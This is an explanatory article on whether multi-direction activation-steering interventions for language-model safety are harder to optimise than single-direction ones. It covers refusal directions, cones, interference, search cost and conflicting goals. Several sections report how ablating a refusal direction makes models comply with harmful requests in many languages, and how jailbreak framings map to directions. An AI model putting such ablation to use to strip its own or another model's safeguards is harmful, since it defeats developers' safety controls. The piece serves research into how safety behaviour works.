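# Are multi-dimensional safety interventions for language models harder to optimise than single-direction ones?

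## What is a single-direction safety intervention, and what would a multi-dimensional one be?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on a large amount of text, then train it again to be useful and safe, which includes refusing to help with crimes, avoiding prejudice and sticking to the truth. This later training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Since about 2023, researchers have also used a lighter method called steering, which leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that pass through the model while it runs. In the simplest version, they shift those numbers along a single direction, or remove their component along it, to make the model refuse more, flatter less or change its behaviour in some other way.

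Safety involves several behaviours, though, and a single direction may not capture even one of them. Some researchers therefore build interventions that act on several things at once. Whether these are harder to optimise than single-direction interventions depends a good deal on what "dimension" and "harder" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's list with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to that list. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. It is a vector, which can be treated as a point in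 a space with one axis per number.

These spaces are large. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of open models from Meta. The model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers per token, while the one with 405 billion has 126 layers and holds 16,384.

Steering relies on the observation that many concepts people recognise correspond roughly to directions in this space. In older word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) distinguishes a weak form of this claim, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that nearly all are. Braun considers the weak form well supported and the strong form almost certainly false for current models. Steering needs only the weak form to be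 true, but the behaviour someone wants to change must be among the features that are approximately directions.

Researchers usually find a direction by taking the difference in means. Suppose a model's activation at each token had only two numbers, and we wanted to find its direction for flattery. Three prompts on which the model flatters the user give the activations (5, 4), (7, 4) and (6, 7), which average to (6, 5). Three prompts on which it answers candidly give (2, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2), which average to (3, 1). Subtracting the candid average from the flattering one gives (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the unit vector d = (0.6, 0.8), which is the flattery direction.

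*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a reason to prefer the mean difference. For pairs of activations, one with the behaviour and one without, it proves that adding the mean difference to the "without" activations brings them closer to their partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. The theorem is about average distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee anything about what the model then writes or about any individual prompt. But the mean difference also did well in the paper's tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering with it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 64% for one taken from the direction of greatest variation among the differences.

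### Adding a direction and ablating it

With a direction in hand there are two standard things to do. The first is to add a multiple of it to the activation h:

h' = h + αd

The strength is α, and the steering vector is αd. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. If a new prompt gives the activation (5, 5), steering against flattery with α = −5 moves it to (2, 1), which is among the candid examples.

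The alternative is ablation, which removes the activation's component along the direction:

h' = h − (h·d)d

The inner product h·d measures how far the activation h extends along d. For h = (5, 5), it is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, so ablation subtracts 7d = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, even those that don't need shifting. It would move the candid example (2, 0) to (−1, −4), far from anything in the data. Ablation has no strength to tune and removes only the component along d that is already there. It can still overshoot, because normal activations can have a nonzero component along d. The candid average (3, 1), for example, has a component of 2.6, which ablation also removes. One published variant therefore resets the component to its average on the contrasting prompts instead of to zero.

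Choosing α is difficult because the useful range is limited and varies between prompts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed the effect of α in a simplified model and checked the predictions on eleven real language models. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it, which leaves a range of α where steering works and the text is still coherent. Below that range steering has little effect, and above it the output collapses onto a few tokens.

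### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made single directions famous in AI safety with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they contrasted activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and token position they considered. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts while disturbing the model least. So even finding a single direction required a search, which can cover hundreds of candidates in a deep model.

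In all 13 models, adding the chosen direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it sharply reduced refusals of harmful ones, which the unmodified models had almost always refused. With the direction added, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed after ablation, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family.

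The results support saying that a single direction largely governs refusal, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully) after the intervention ranged from 4.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 84.3% for one of the Qwen models. Much of that spread comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, which affected the Llama 2 models far more than the Qwen models. Arditi and colleagues called the work an existence proof, warned that it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models, and acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

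Later work has qualified the finding, with several groups reporting more than one refusal direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (October 2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They confirmed that one direction suffices for the refusals that safety training produces, but found that even five did not reliably control refusals that arise in other ways. Most recent steering experiments use models of about 2 to 14 billion parameters, so the 72-billion-parameter result from 2024 is still near the top of the publicly tested range, and the commercial models of late 2026 are far above it.

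### How steering differs from fine-tuning

The established way to change a model's behaviour is fine-tuning, which alters its weights through further training on chosen examples. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting the path a text takes through it. Steering needs less computation and data, and switching it off restores the original model exactly. Fine-tuning is hard to reverse, but it suits changes that should be permanent and apply broadly. Based on a survey of earlier results, they rate steering as more specific, with less effect on unrelated abilities, though they call these ratings indicative. They also list interference between overlapping steering directions as an open problem.

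The line between steering a model's activations and changing its weights is not sharp. If one step of a model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, then changing W to W + ΔW adds ΔW·x to the output. This shifts the activations, as steering does, but the shift depends on x, whereas a fixed steering vector is the same for every input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses this kind of correspondence to establish a first-order equivalence between weight changes and activation changes, meaning one that holds for small changes but may fail for large ones. Its trained form of steering came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters.

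There is also direct evidence that fine-tuning and steering are not interchangeable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied how far an unsafe persona instilled in one domain spreads to others. When researchers fine-tuned only a block of layers, the spread weakened almost steadily as the block moved deeper into the model, but steering the same model at different depths showed no consistent trend. A result about one method at a given layer is therefore weak evidence about the other method at the same layer.

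### Three senses of "dimension"

A single-direction intervention adds or ablates one d. Researchers describe an intervention as multi-dimensional for at least three different reasons.

One is that a single behaviour may involve several directions. Addition then becomes

h' = h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₖdₖ

with a separate strength for each direction. Ablation removes everything that lies in the space the k directions span. (If the directions are not at right angles, removing them one by one from the original activation would subtract their shared part more than once, so the projection has to treat them jointly.) The number of independent directions is the intervention's rank. Refusal again supplies an example. A model may decline to help someone bully a child because its safety training taught it to, or decline to explain nuclear fusion because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. The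 wording of the two replies can be almost identical. Yet when Wang, Miehling and colleagues took the directions behind the safety refusal and ablated them, the instructed refusal barely weakened.

An intervention can also be multi-dimensional in the sense that it covers several categories of harm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that involves both a privacy violation and financial fraud, where steering against the privacy violation alone can leave the fraud untouched. Its method, CAM-Steer, starts with one direction for each of seven harm categories, such as violence, self-harm and drugs, then blends them into one combined direction for each prompt before steering. The change it makes to any one activation therefore still lies along a single direction.

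"Multi-dimensional" can also refer to having several safety goals, meaning distinct behaviours that developers want to improve or preserve. A developer might want a model to invent fewer facts while still refusing harmful requests and not becoming more biased. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 18 datasets, grouped into nine areas that include refusal, bias, hallucination (made-up or unsupported statements) and sycophancy. They steer toward one goal at a time and measure all the others. In their tests, steering against hallucination also moved models' political leanings, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. These interventions were single-direction, though they were judged on many dimensions. Developers can also train several goals into the weights together, which need not involve an explicit direction.

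These senses vary independently, since an intervention may use several directions to serve one goal, or disturb several goals by changing a single direction. For example, evidence that refusal has rank three would not establish whether refusal and honesty are hard to improve together.

### Four meanings of "harder to optimise"

In the plainest sense, an intervention is harder to optimise if finding good settings takes more computation. Siu and colleagues try every second layer between a quarter and four-fifths of the way through the model, with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. For a 32-layer model, that means about nine layers and seven strengths, or some 60 settings for one direction. Five directions with separate strengths on the same grid would give 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations at each layer. A method can avoid this search by learning the strengths or calculating them from the prompt,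 but someone must then tune the rule that does so. There are also settings besides strength and layer. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists 14 adjustable settings in an ordinary steering set-up and holds most of them fixed.

"Harder" can also mean a worse result on the target. SteeringSafety scores this as the share of the available improvement that a method achieves:

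effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100% and counts as 0.5. With addition, extra directions cannot lower the best attainable score on the tuning prompts, because setting their strengths to zero gives back the single-direction method. If several directions do worse than one on those prompts, either the search missed the best setting or the method fixed the strengths badly in advance. Extra goals can lower the best attainable score on the first goal, because each one rules out some settings that would have been best for that goal alone. In practice, steering can lower the score it is meant to raise. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that K-Steering, a method designed to control several attributes at once, lowered Qwen3-8B's defence success rate (the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely)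 from 83.5% to 76.0% on prompts that combined four harm categories.

A third possibility is that the target improves but other things change with it. Siu and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it as the root mean square of the changes on all the benchmarks the intervention did not target, so a gain on one cannot cancel a loss on another. Such side effects are common even with one direction. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three open models toward about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and scored each output on a list of 67. They found a statistically significant link in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, though random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. Some side effects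 directly affect safety. In one case in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a model toward "self-awareness" brought the attack success rate to 42%. Checking for side effects also takes a lot of computation, and Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated texts per model.

An intervention may work on the prompts it was tuned on but fail on new ones. Braun notes that steering vectors often help on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on particular prompts, and that they become less reliable when the wording around a request changes. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of the prompts. Very high strengths worked on nearly all of them but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. Poor transfer is a particular concern for methods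 with many adjustable strengths, because they can more easily overfit to the tuning prompts.

Designers can reduce one of these difficulties by accepting more of another, sometimes without saying so. Siu and colleagues normally discard any setting that changes a model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. They also report results without that filter, and these show the largest effect on the target. Whether one direction or several performs better can therefore depend on how much each method was allowed to change those predictions.

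## How many directions carry a model's safety behaviour?

Most research on whether a single behaviour involves several directions concerns refusal, and published counts range from one direction to five or more. The counts differ partly because researchers are counting different things. One direction may be enough to control refusal in a model even if several others would also work and still more contribute to the model's decision to refuse.

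### One direction in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed from English prompts reflects English wording rather than refusal in general. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Thai and Yoruba. They computed the direction from the English prompts by difference in means, then ablated it while open models from four families answered 572 harmful prompts in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language.

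Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts transferred too. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ablating any one of them raised compliance with harmful prompts to around 90% or more in every language where the models normally refuse reliably. Adding a direction had the opposite effect, and with the English one added, Gemma 2 9B complied with no harmful prompts in most languages.

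The transfer works because the directions for different languages are nearly parallel. However, languages differ in how cleanly the model separates harmful from harmless requests, and a shared refusal direction is of limited use if the model often fails to identify requests it should refuse. On a standard clustering score, where higher means better separated, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Safety was worst in Yoruba, where the same model complied with 83% of harmful prompts before any intervention. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B still left its compliance with harmful Yoruba prompts at 28%, down from 58%.

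This is good evidence that one direction can be enough across very different inputs. But the experiment varied the language and kept the requests the same, so it doesn't test whether different kinds of harm or different ways of disguising a request involve other directions. It also couldn't have revealed a second direction, because difference in means always returns one vector, however many features distinguish the two sets of prompts.

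### What safety fine-tuning changes

Another approach is to compare one model before and after safety training. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. Many of the harmful prompts used known jailbreaks, which are ways of disguising a request so that a model answers it. Training cut the average harmfulness score of the model's replies to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05.

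At each layer, Pan and colleagues recorded the activation for the first token of the reply, before fine-tuning (x) and after it (x′). They then fitted the linear map that best predicts one from the other:

x′ ≈ Wx + b

If fine-tuning had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. The matrix W − I therefore describes how the change depends on the original activation. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pieces. Each piece measures how far the activation extends along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another vector. The measured directions are at right angles to each other, and each piece's singular value σ gives its size.

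A few pieces usually account for most of the change. The effective rank is the number needed to reach a chosen share τ of the total:

k = the smallest r for which (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

A reported effective rank means little without its threshold, τ. Suppose the singular values are 6, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares are 36, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 42. The largest square accounts for 86% of that total, and the largest two for 95%. The effective rank is therefore 1 if τ is 80% and 2 if τ is 90%.

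Pan and colleagues tried two kinds of training. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of correct output, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold they used. It then rose, peaked near layer 20 of 32, and returned to 1 at the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the rank was still rising at the last layer. They suspect that the paired answers led to more varied outputs. These counts exclude the offset b, so a shift that is identical for every prompt, such as one from a fixed steering vector, would leave the effective rank unchanged.

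Pan and colleagues call the largest piece at each layer the dominant direction. In later layers it predicted well whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's refusals. These results agree with the single-direction account. The smaller directions at layer 14, however, responded to how a request was framed. One responded to fictional or hypothetical framing, another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and a third to imaginary scenarios combined with an instruction to begin the reply eagerly.

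These smaller directions influence refusal through the dominant one. Pan and colleagues traced contributions from layer 14 to the dominant direction at layer 25. Each of the three smaller directions contributed roughly a fifth as much as layer 14's own dominant direction, and the one for fictional framing pushed against refusal. When the direction for eager openings was removed, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks but still refused the others. Suppressing most of the smaller directions together, without altering the dominant one, also reduced refusals. The dominant direction therefore seems to represent the decision to refuse, while others represent some of the information behind that decision.

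The number of smaller directions may depend as much on the training data as on the model. These directions match the jailbreak styles in the fine-tuning set, and Pan and colleagues suggest that some reflect spurious correlations, meaning surface patterns that happened to accompany harmful requests. They expect the effective rank to grow with more varied data and larger models. Their method also detects only what fine-tuning changed, and this Llama model already refused many harmful requests beforehand.

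Over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, may involve more directions than correct refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts how many components it takes to cover 80% of the variance in a model's activations when it refuses. Over-refusal needed substantially more components than refusal of harmful requests, which had more of its variance in the leading component. This suggests that a single direction could miss much of what causes over-refusal. However, some of the variance may have no effect on whether the model refuses.

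### Refusal cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, which improves a candidate in many small steps, to search for directions with two effects on a model's output. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They searched seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

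The search helped even for a single direction. The directions it found controlled refusal under ablation about as well as difference-in-means directions, and did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take N unit vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other. The cone they define is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

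In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). In a refusal cone, every direction must have both properties on its own, which is a stronger requirement than N separate directions having them. The strengths λᵢ can't be negative because subtracting one refusal direction from another might cancel the effect.

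Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly at the fifth dimension. Performance declined less in larger Qwen 2.5 models than in smaller ones, perhaps because larger models have more room for distinct directions. The 14-billion-parameter model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and the 1.5-billion one uses 1,536. A cone's reported dimension can also include basis vectors that don't work, because when every candidate set contained at least one that failed, the researchers kept the set whose samples worked best.

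Because they ablated these directions one at a time, a five-dimensional cone means that many different single directions can each control refusal to some degree, not that controlling refusal takes five directions. This fits the results of Wang, Miehling and colleagues, who found that using more than one direction did not improve control of safety-trained refusals, yet three ways of extracting that one direction gave distinct vectors that worked about equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports eleven refusal directions with similar steering effects, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found no meaningful safety benefit from ablating more than one.

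A cone could arise even if refusal depended on just one underlying direction, v. Suppose N perpendicular vectors each have a cosine similarity of 1/√N with v (cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). Any combination of them with non-negative weights then has a cosine similarity of at least 1/√N with v. With five vectors the minimum is about 0.45, so adding any direction in the cone would push the model toward refusal. Ablation would be less effective, because ablating a direction whose cosine similarity with v is c removes only c² of an activation that lies along v, or 20% when c is 0.45.

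This simple picture matches two of the results: weak directions become more common as the cone gains dimensions, and inducing refusal is easier than removing it. Wollschläger and colleagues report that nearly all directions induced refusal even in their higher-dimensional Qwen cones. So finding a cone is weak evidence for several separate mechanisms.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on Gemma 2 2B that drew a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept whichever worked best on each prompt. This beat the same number of random retries with one direction, which suggests that different directions matter for different prompts. The advantage disappeared with many samples.

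Some newer models fit the single-direction view less well. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compared several ways of finding directions in Qwen 3 models. Ablating one direction had a large effect at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but a much smaller one at 8 and 14 billion, whichever method was used to find it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar failure in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On a varied set of harmful requests, the best of three directions stopped only 4% of refusals while keeping the text coherent.

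Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Arditi and colleagues (2024) sharply reduced refusals with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Unlike those models, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS write out long reasoning before they answer, which may spread the decision to refuse over many tokens. These models may also have a good single direction that the methods missed. Either way, the 2024 result is weak evidence that one direction controls refusal in newer reasoning models.

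### Why orthogonal directions can still affect each other

The vectors that define a cone are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so they act as separate controls within a single layer. Ablating one vector, d₂, does not change the activation's component along another, d₁. But later layers compute new values from the altered activation, and these can change the component along d₁.

Suppose an activation is (1, 3), with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and the next layer adds the second number to the first, which normally gives (4, 3). If d₂ is ablated before that layer, the activation becomes (1, 0) and the layer leaves it unchanged. The ablation doesn't immediately change the component along d₁, but one layer later that component is 1 instead of 4.

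Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the one found by difference in means, then ablated each in turn while the model processed 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x⁽ˡ⁾ be the normal activation at layer l, and let x̃⁽ˡ⁾ be the activation at the same layer when d₂ has been ablated throughout the model. The condition requires

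cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, d₁) = cos(x̃⁽ˡ⁾, d₁)

at every layer considered, and the same with d₁ and d₂ exchanged. In other words, ablating one direction must not change how strongly the other is present anywhere in those layers. Exact equality is too much to ask of a real model, so the search penalises the squared difference between the two sides. It applies the penalty to the first 90% of layers, because enforcing it close to the output constrained the model too much.

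Even under this condition, the search found several refusal directions that were close to independent of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together had a steadily larger effect. Ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction, though the gains diminished beyond four. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. Changing the prompt alone could also weaken one of the independent directions, so that direction plays a role even without artificial interventions.

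These results support the several-directions view more strongly than the cones do, because the effects add together. They don't prove that refusal has several separate mechanisms, because two directions could leave each other unchanged but still feed into the same step near the output, where the condition no longer applies.

### A difficult search or a limited supply?

Each additional independent direction was generally weaker than the ones before it, though still clearly better than a random direction. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that either the optimisation gets harder, because each new direction must be independent of all the earlier ones, or the model has only a limited number of directions that contribute independently to refusal. A better search would make multi-directional steering more effective under the first explanation but would add little under the second.

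Some evidence suggests that the search may limit how many directions are found. Results varied so much between runs that the researchers trained five candidates for each independent direction and kept the best. They also optimised all the directions toward the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They favour a limit in the model as the reason the cones in Gemma 2 2B stop improving at four dimensions. Their evidence is that the algorithm couldn't find a suitable fifth vector, but one would also expect that from an inadequate search.

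Winninger's comparison gives another reason to doubt the cone search. One method in it trains a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, then extracts the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. In Qwen 3 8B, ablating five of these directions had more than twice the effect of ablating five from the cone search. Finding the classifier-based directions took seconds on a laptop, while the cone search took hours.

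The comparison isn't entirely fair to the cone search, which looks for directions that work individually, whereas Winninger ablated them together. Directions in the cone must also induce refusal when added, and most of the classifier's directions failed this test. Adding the second one induced some refusals but soon made the output incoherent, and adding the third to fifth had little or no effect. Winninger also warns that the scores depend on the model that judges the replies. The result shows that cone search can miss directions that matter for ablation, but not that the model has more independent refusal directions than Wollschläger and colleagues found.

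The simplest experiment that could distinguish these explanations is to repeat the search with more starting points, more training data and more varied target replies. If the fourth and fifth independent directions keep getting stronger, the original search was inadequate. If they level off at the same strength under several unrelated methods, it becomes more likely that the model has only a limited number of strong independent directions.

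Researchers could also search for a first refusal direction while requiring it to be independent of four directions for unrelated behaviours that are strongly present in the model's activations. This constrains the optimiser about as much as a search for a fifth refusal direction, but doesn't use up any refusal directions. If the result is as weak as a fifth independent refusal direction, the constraints explain the decline. If it stays strong, the model is probably running out of independent refusal directions.

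It would also help to run the search on models known to differ in how concentrated refusal is. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) shows how to produce such models. It measures concentration by stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the singular values 6, 2, 1 and 1, this is 42/36, or about 1.17. A value near 1 means one direction dominates. Calculating stable rank doesn't require choosing a threshold.

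Labunets argues that refusal becomes concentrated in a few directions partly because refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words, so training pushes the activations for very different requests in a similar direction. For the first tokens of the training refusals, Labunets proves that the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. The stable rank is therefore 1 if every refusal begins the same way and 4 if refusals are split equally among four openings. A model's activations needn't follow this formula, but the stable rank of refusal activations in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, was only about 1 to 3.

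Labunets tested the explanation by training copies of OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and comparing the copies at similar refusal rates. More varied openings raised the stable rank, and ablating a single direction then removed fewer refusals. The number of directions behind refusal therefore seems to depend partly on how developers write the training examples, at least in a model this small.

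If the search for independent directions, run on such a series of models, found more strong directions in the copies with higher stable rank, that would suggest that the supply of directions sets the limit. An equally steep decline in every copy would suggest that the search sets it, though less conclusively, since a higher stable rank doesn't guarantee more independent mechanisms. Labunets left ablation of several directions for later work.

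## Why should aiming at several safety targets at once be harder?

Even if a model had plenty of strong, independent directions, using several of them at once, or pursuing several safety goals, could still be difficult because the directions may interfere with each other, the number of possible settings grows quickly, the goals may conflict, and there are more combinations to test. Some of these difficulties are easy to fix, and others affect single-direction interventions just as much.

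### Interference between directions

Let d₁ and d₂ be unit directions for two behaviours, with cosine similarity c. Adding d₁ at strength 1 moves the activation by 1 along d₁, but also by c along d₂. Adding both at strength 1 therefore moves it by 1 + c along each. If c is 0.5, the activation moves 1.5 along each, 50% further than intended. If c is −0.5, the two vectors partly cancel, and the activation moves only 0.5 along each.

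The right strengths, α₁ and α₂, are the solution of two equations, where m₁ and m₂ are the intended movements:

α₁ + cα₂ = m₁

cα₁ + α₂ = m₂

For any number of directions, the strengths α needed to move the activation by the amounts m satisfy Gα = m, where G is the matrix of inner products between the directions. To move by 1 along each of two unit directions, d₁ and d₂, with inner product c, both strengths must be 1/(1 + c), which is 2/3 for c = 0.5 and 2 for c = −0.5. The same equations can be used to change one behaviour while protecting another. With c = 0.5, strengths of 4/3 and −2/3 move the activation by 1 along d₁ and leave its component along d₂ unchanged.

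A computer solves these equations almost instantly, so overlap between directions is a weak reason to expect difficulty. The size of the total shift is a bigger problem. Moving by 1 along both directions takes a vector of length √(2/(1 + c)), which is about 1.15 for c = 0.5, 2 for c = −0.5 and 4.5 for c = −0.9. Even mild opposition adds up across many directions. If seven directions each have a cosine of −0.1 with all the others, plain addition moves the activation by only 1 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.4 along each. Each direction must then be scaled by 2.5 to move the activation by 1, which makes the total shift about 4.2 long, compared with 1 for a single direction. Longer shifts are riskier because the output collapses when steering is too strong, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed.

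Overlaps of this size occur in practice. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. At a middle layer, the cosine between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" was −0.45, and the cosine between those for "casual" and "empathetic" was 0.46. In a second set of vectors, for character traits such as deception and empathy, the longest was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. When such vectors are added without rescaling, the longest ones dominate the sum.

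Ghasemi and colleagues then steered the model by plain addition toward every combination of one, two or three tones, using one shared strength per combination. On average, 95% of the targeted tones improved with one target, 49% with two and 35% with three. Interference probably explains only part of this drop, because their own method, designed to avoid interference, fell almost as steeply, from 97% to 55% and then 48%. Some tones also inherently conflict, since a reply can't easily be both extremely brief and full of research citations. The unsteered model's average score also rose, from 3.8 out of 10 for single tones to 5.1 for pairs, even though each tone appeared equally often. The AI judge may therefore have scored combinations differently, which would leave less room for improvement.

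Vectors that are nearly at right angles should combine more easily. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It used one vector to change the language of the reply, one to shorten it and one, as a probe, to suppress refusals. All three pairs were nearly at right angles, with cosines near zero. Combining the language and refusal vectors worked better, on average, than asking for both changes in the prompt, but combining the language and brevity vectors generally worked worse than asking.

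Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to a slight overlap between the language and brevity vectors in later layers. The comparison with prompting suggests another explanation. Models readily follow an instruction to be brief but often refuse a harmful request even when told not to, so prompting was a much easier baseline to beat for refusal than for brevity.

Correcting the strengths with G is also limited because the matrix describes only one layer. The refusal experiments showed that even directions at right angles can affect each other through later layers. Finding strengths that account for these effects requires running the model.

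### The cost of the search

Siu and colleagues use a grid of about nine layers and seven strengths, so one direction needs about 63 trials. Each further direction multiplies that number by seven if all directions share a layer, or by about 63 if each can have its own.

| Directions | Trials with one shared layer | Trials with a separate layer for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 3 | 3,087 | 250,047 |
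| 7 | 7,411,887 | about 3.9 trillion |

At one trial per minute, the shared-layer search would take about an hour for one direction, two days for three and 14 years for seven.

Kang and colleagues avoided a joint search by tuning each vector alone, trying five strengths at each of four layers, and then combining the vectors without retuning them. This takes 60 trials for three vectors, whereas a joint search would take 20³ = 8,000. Tuning the vectors separately works well only if the best strength for one depends little on the others.

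When the score depends heavily on the strengths of several directions, gradients are a better option. A single backward pass through the model gives the effect of a small change in each strength on the score, so the computation per step hardly grows with the number of directions. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to search over all the numbers in a direction at once, thousands of values in total. But gradients need a score that changes smoothly with the model's output probabilities. A judge's verdict on a finished reply doesn't, so researchers optimise a substitute, such as the probability of a particular refusal. The best setting for the substitute may not be the best for the behaviour.

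Gradient descent also needs a single number to improve. With several goals, the usual solution is a weighted sum of their scores, known as linear scalarisation:

total = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ

Here fᵢ is the score on goal i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Someone has to choose the weights, and *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) notes that this search takes more compute with every added task. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two goals, 66 ways among three and 8,008 among seven. For fine-tuning, testing each division would take a separate training run.

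Research on multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks together, suggests that an exhaustive search is often unnecessary. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added up the task losses with equal weights. Combined with standard regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting), this matched or beat more complex multi-task optimisers. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, found that good weights have recognisable features, such as gradients of similar size across tasks, and used these to pick weights without a full search. These studies didn't test safety goals, where a small loss on one goal may matter more than a large gain on another. Still, they suggest that the rapid growth in the number of trials comes from grid search and is avoidable even with many directions.

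### Conflicting goals and the Pareto front

Better search doesn't help if the goals conflict. Suppose an intervention has three settings, and we score each on how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones.

| Setting | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 65% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 90% |

Switching between any two of these settings improves one score and worsens the other. All three therefore lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no goal can be improved without worsening another. A setting that scored 60% on both would not be on the front, because B is better on both.

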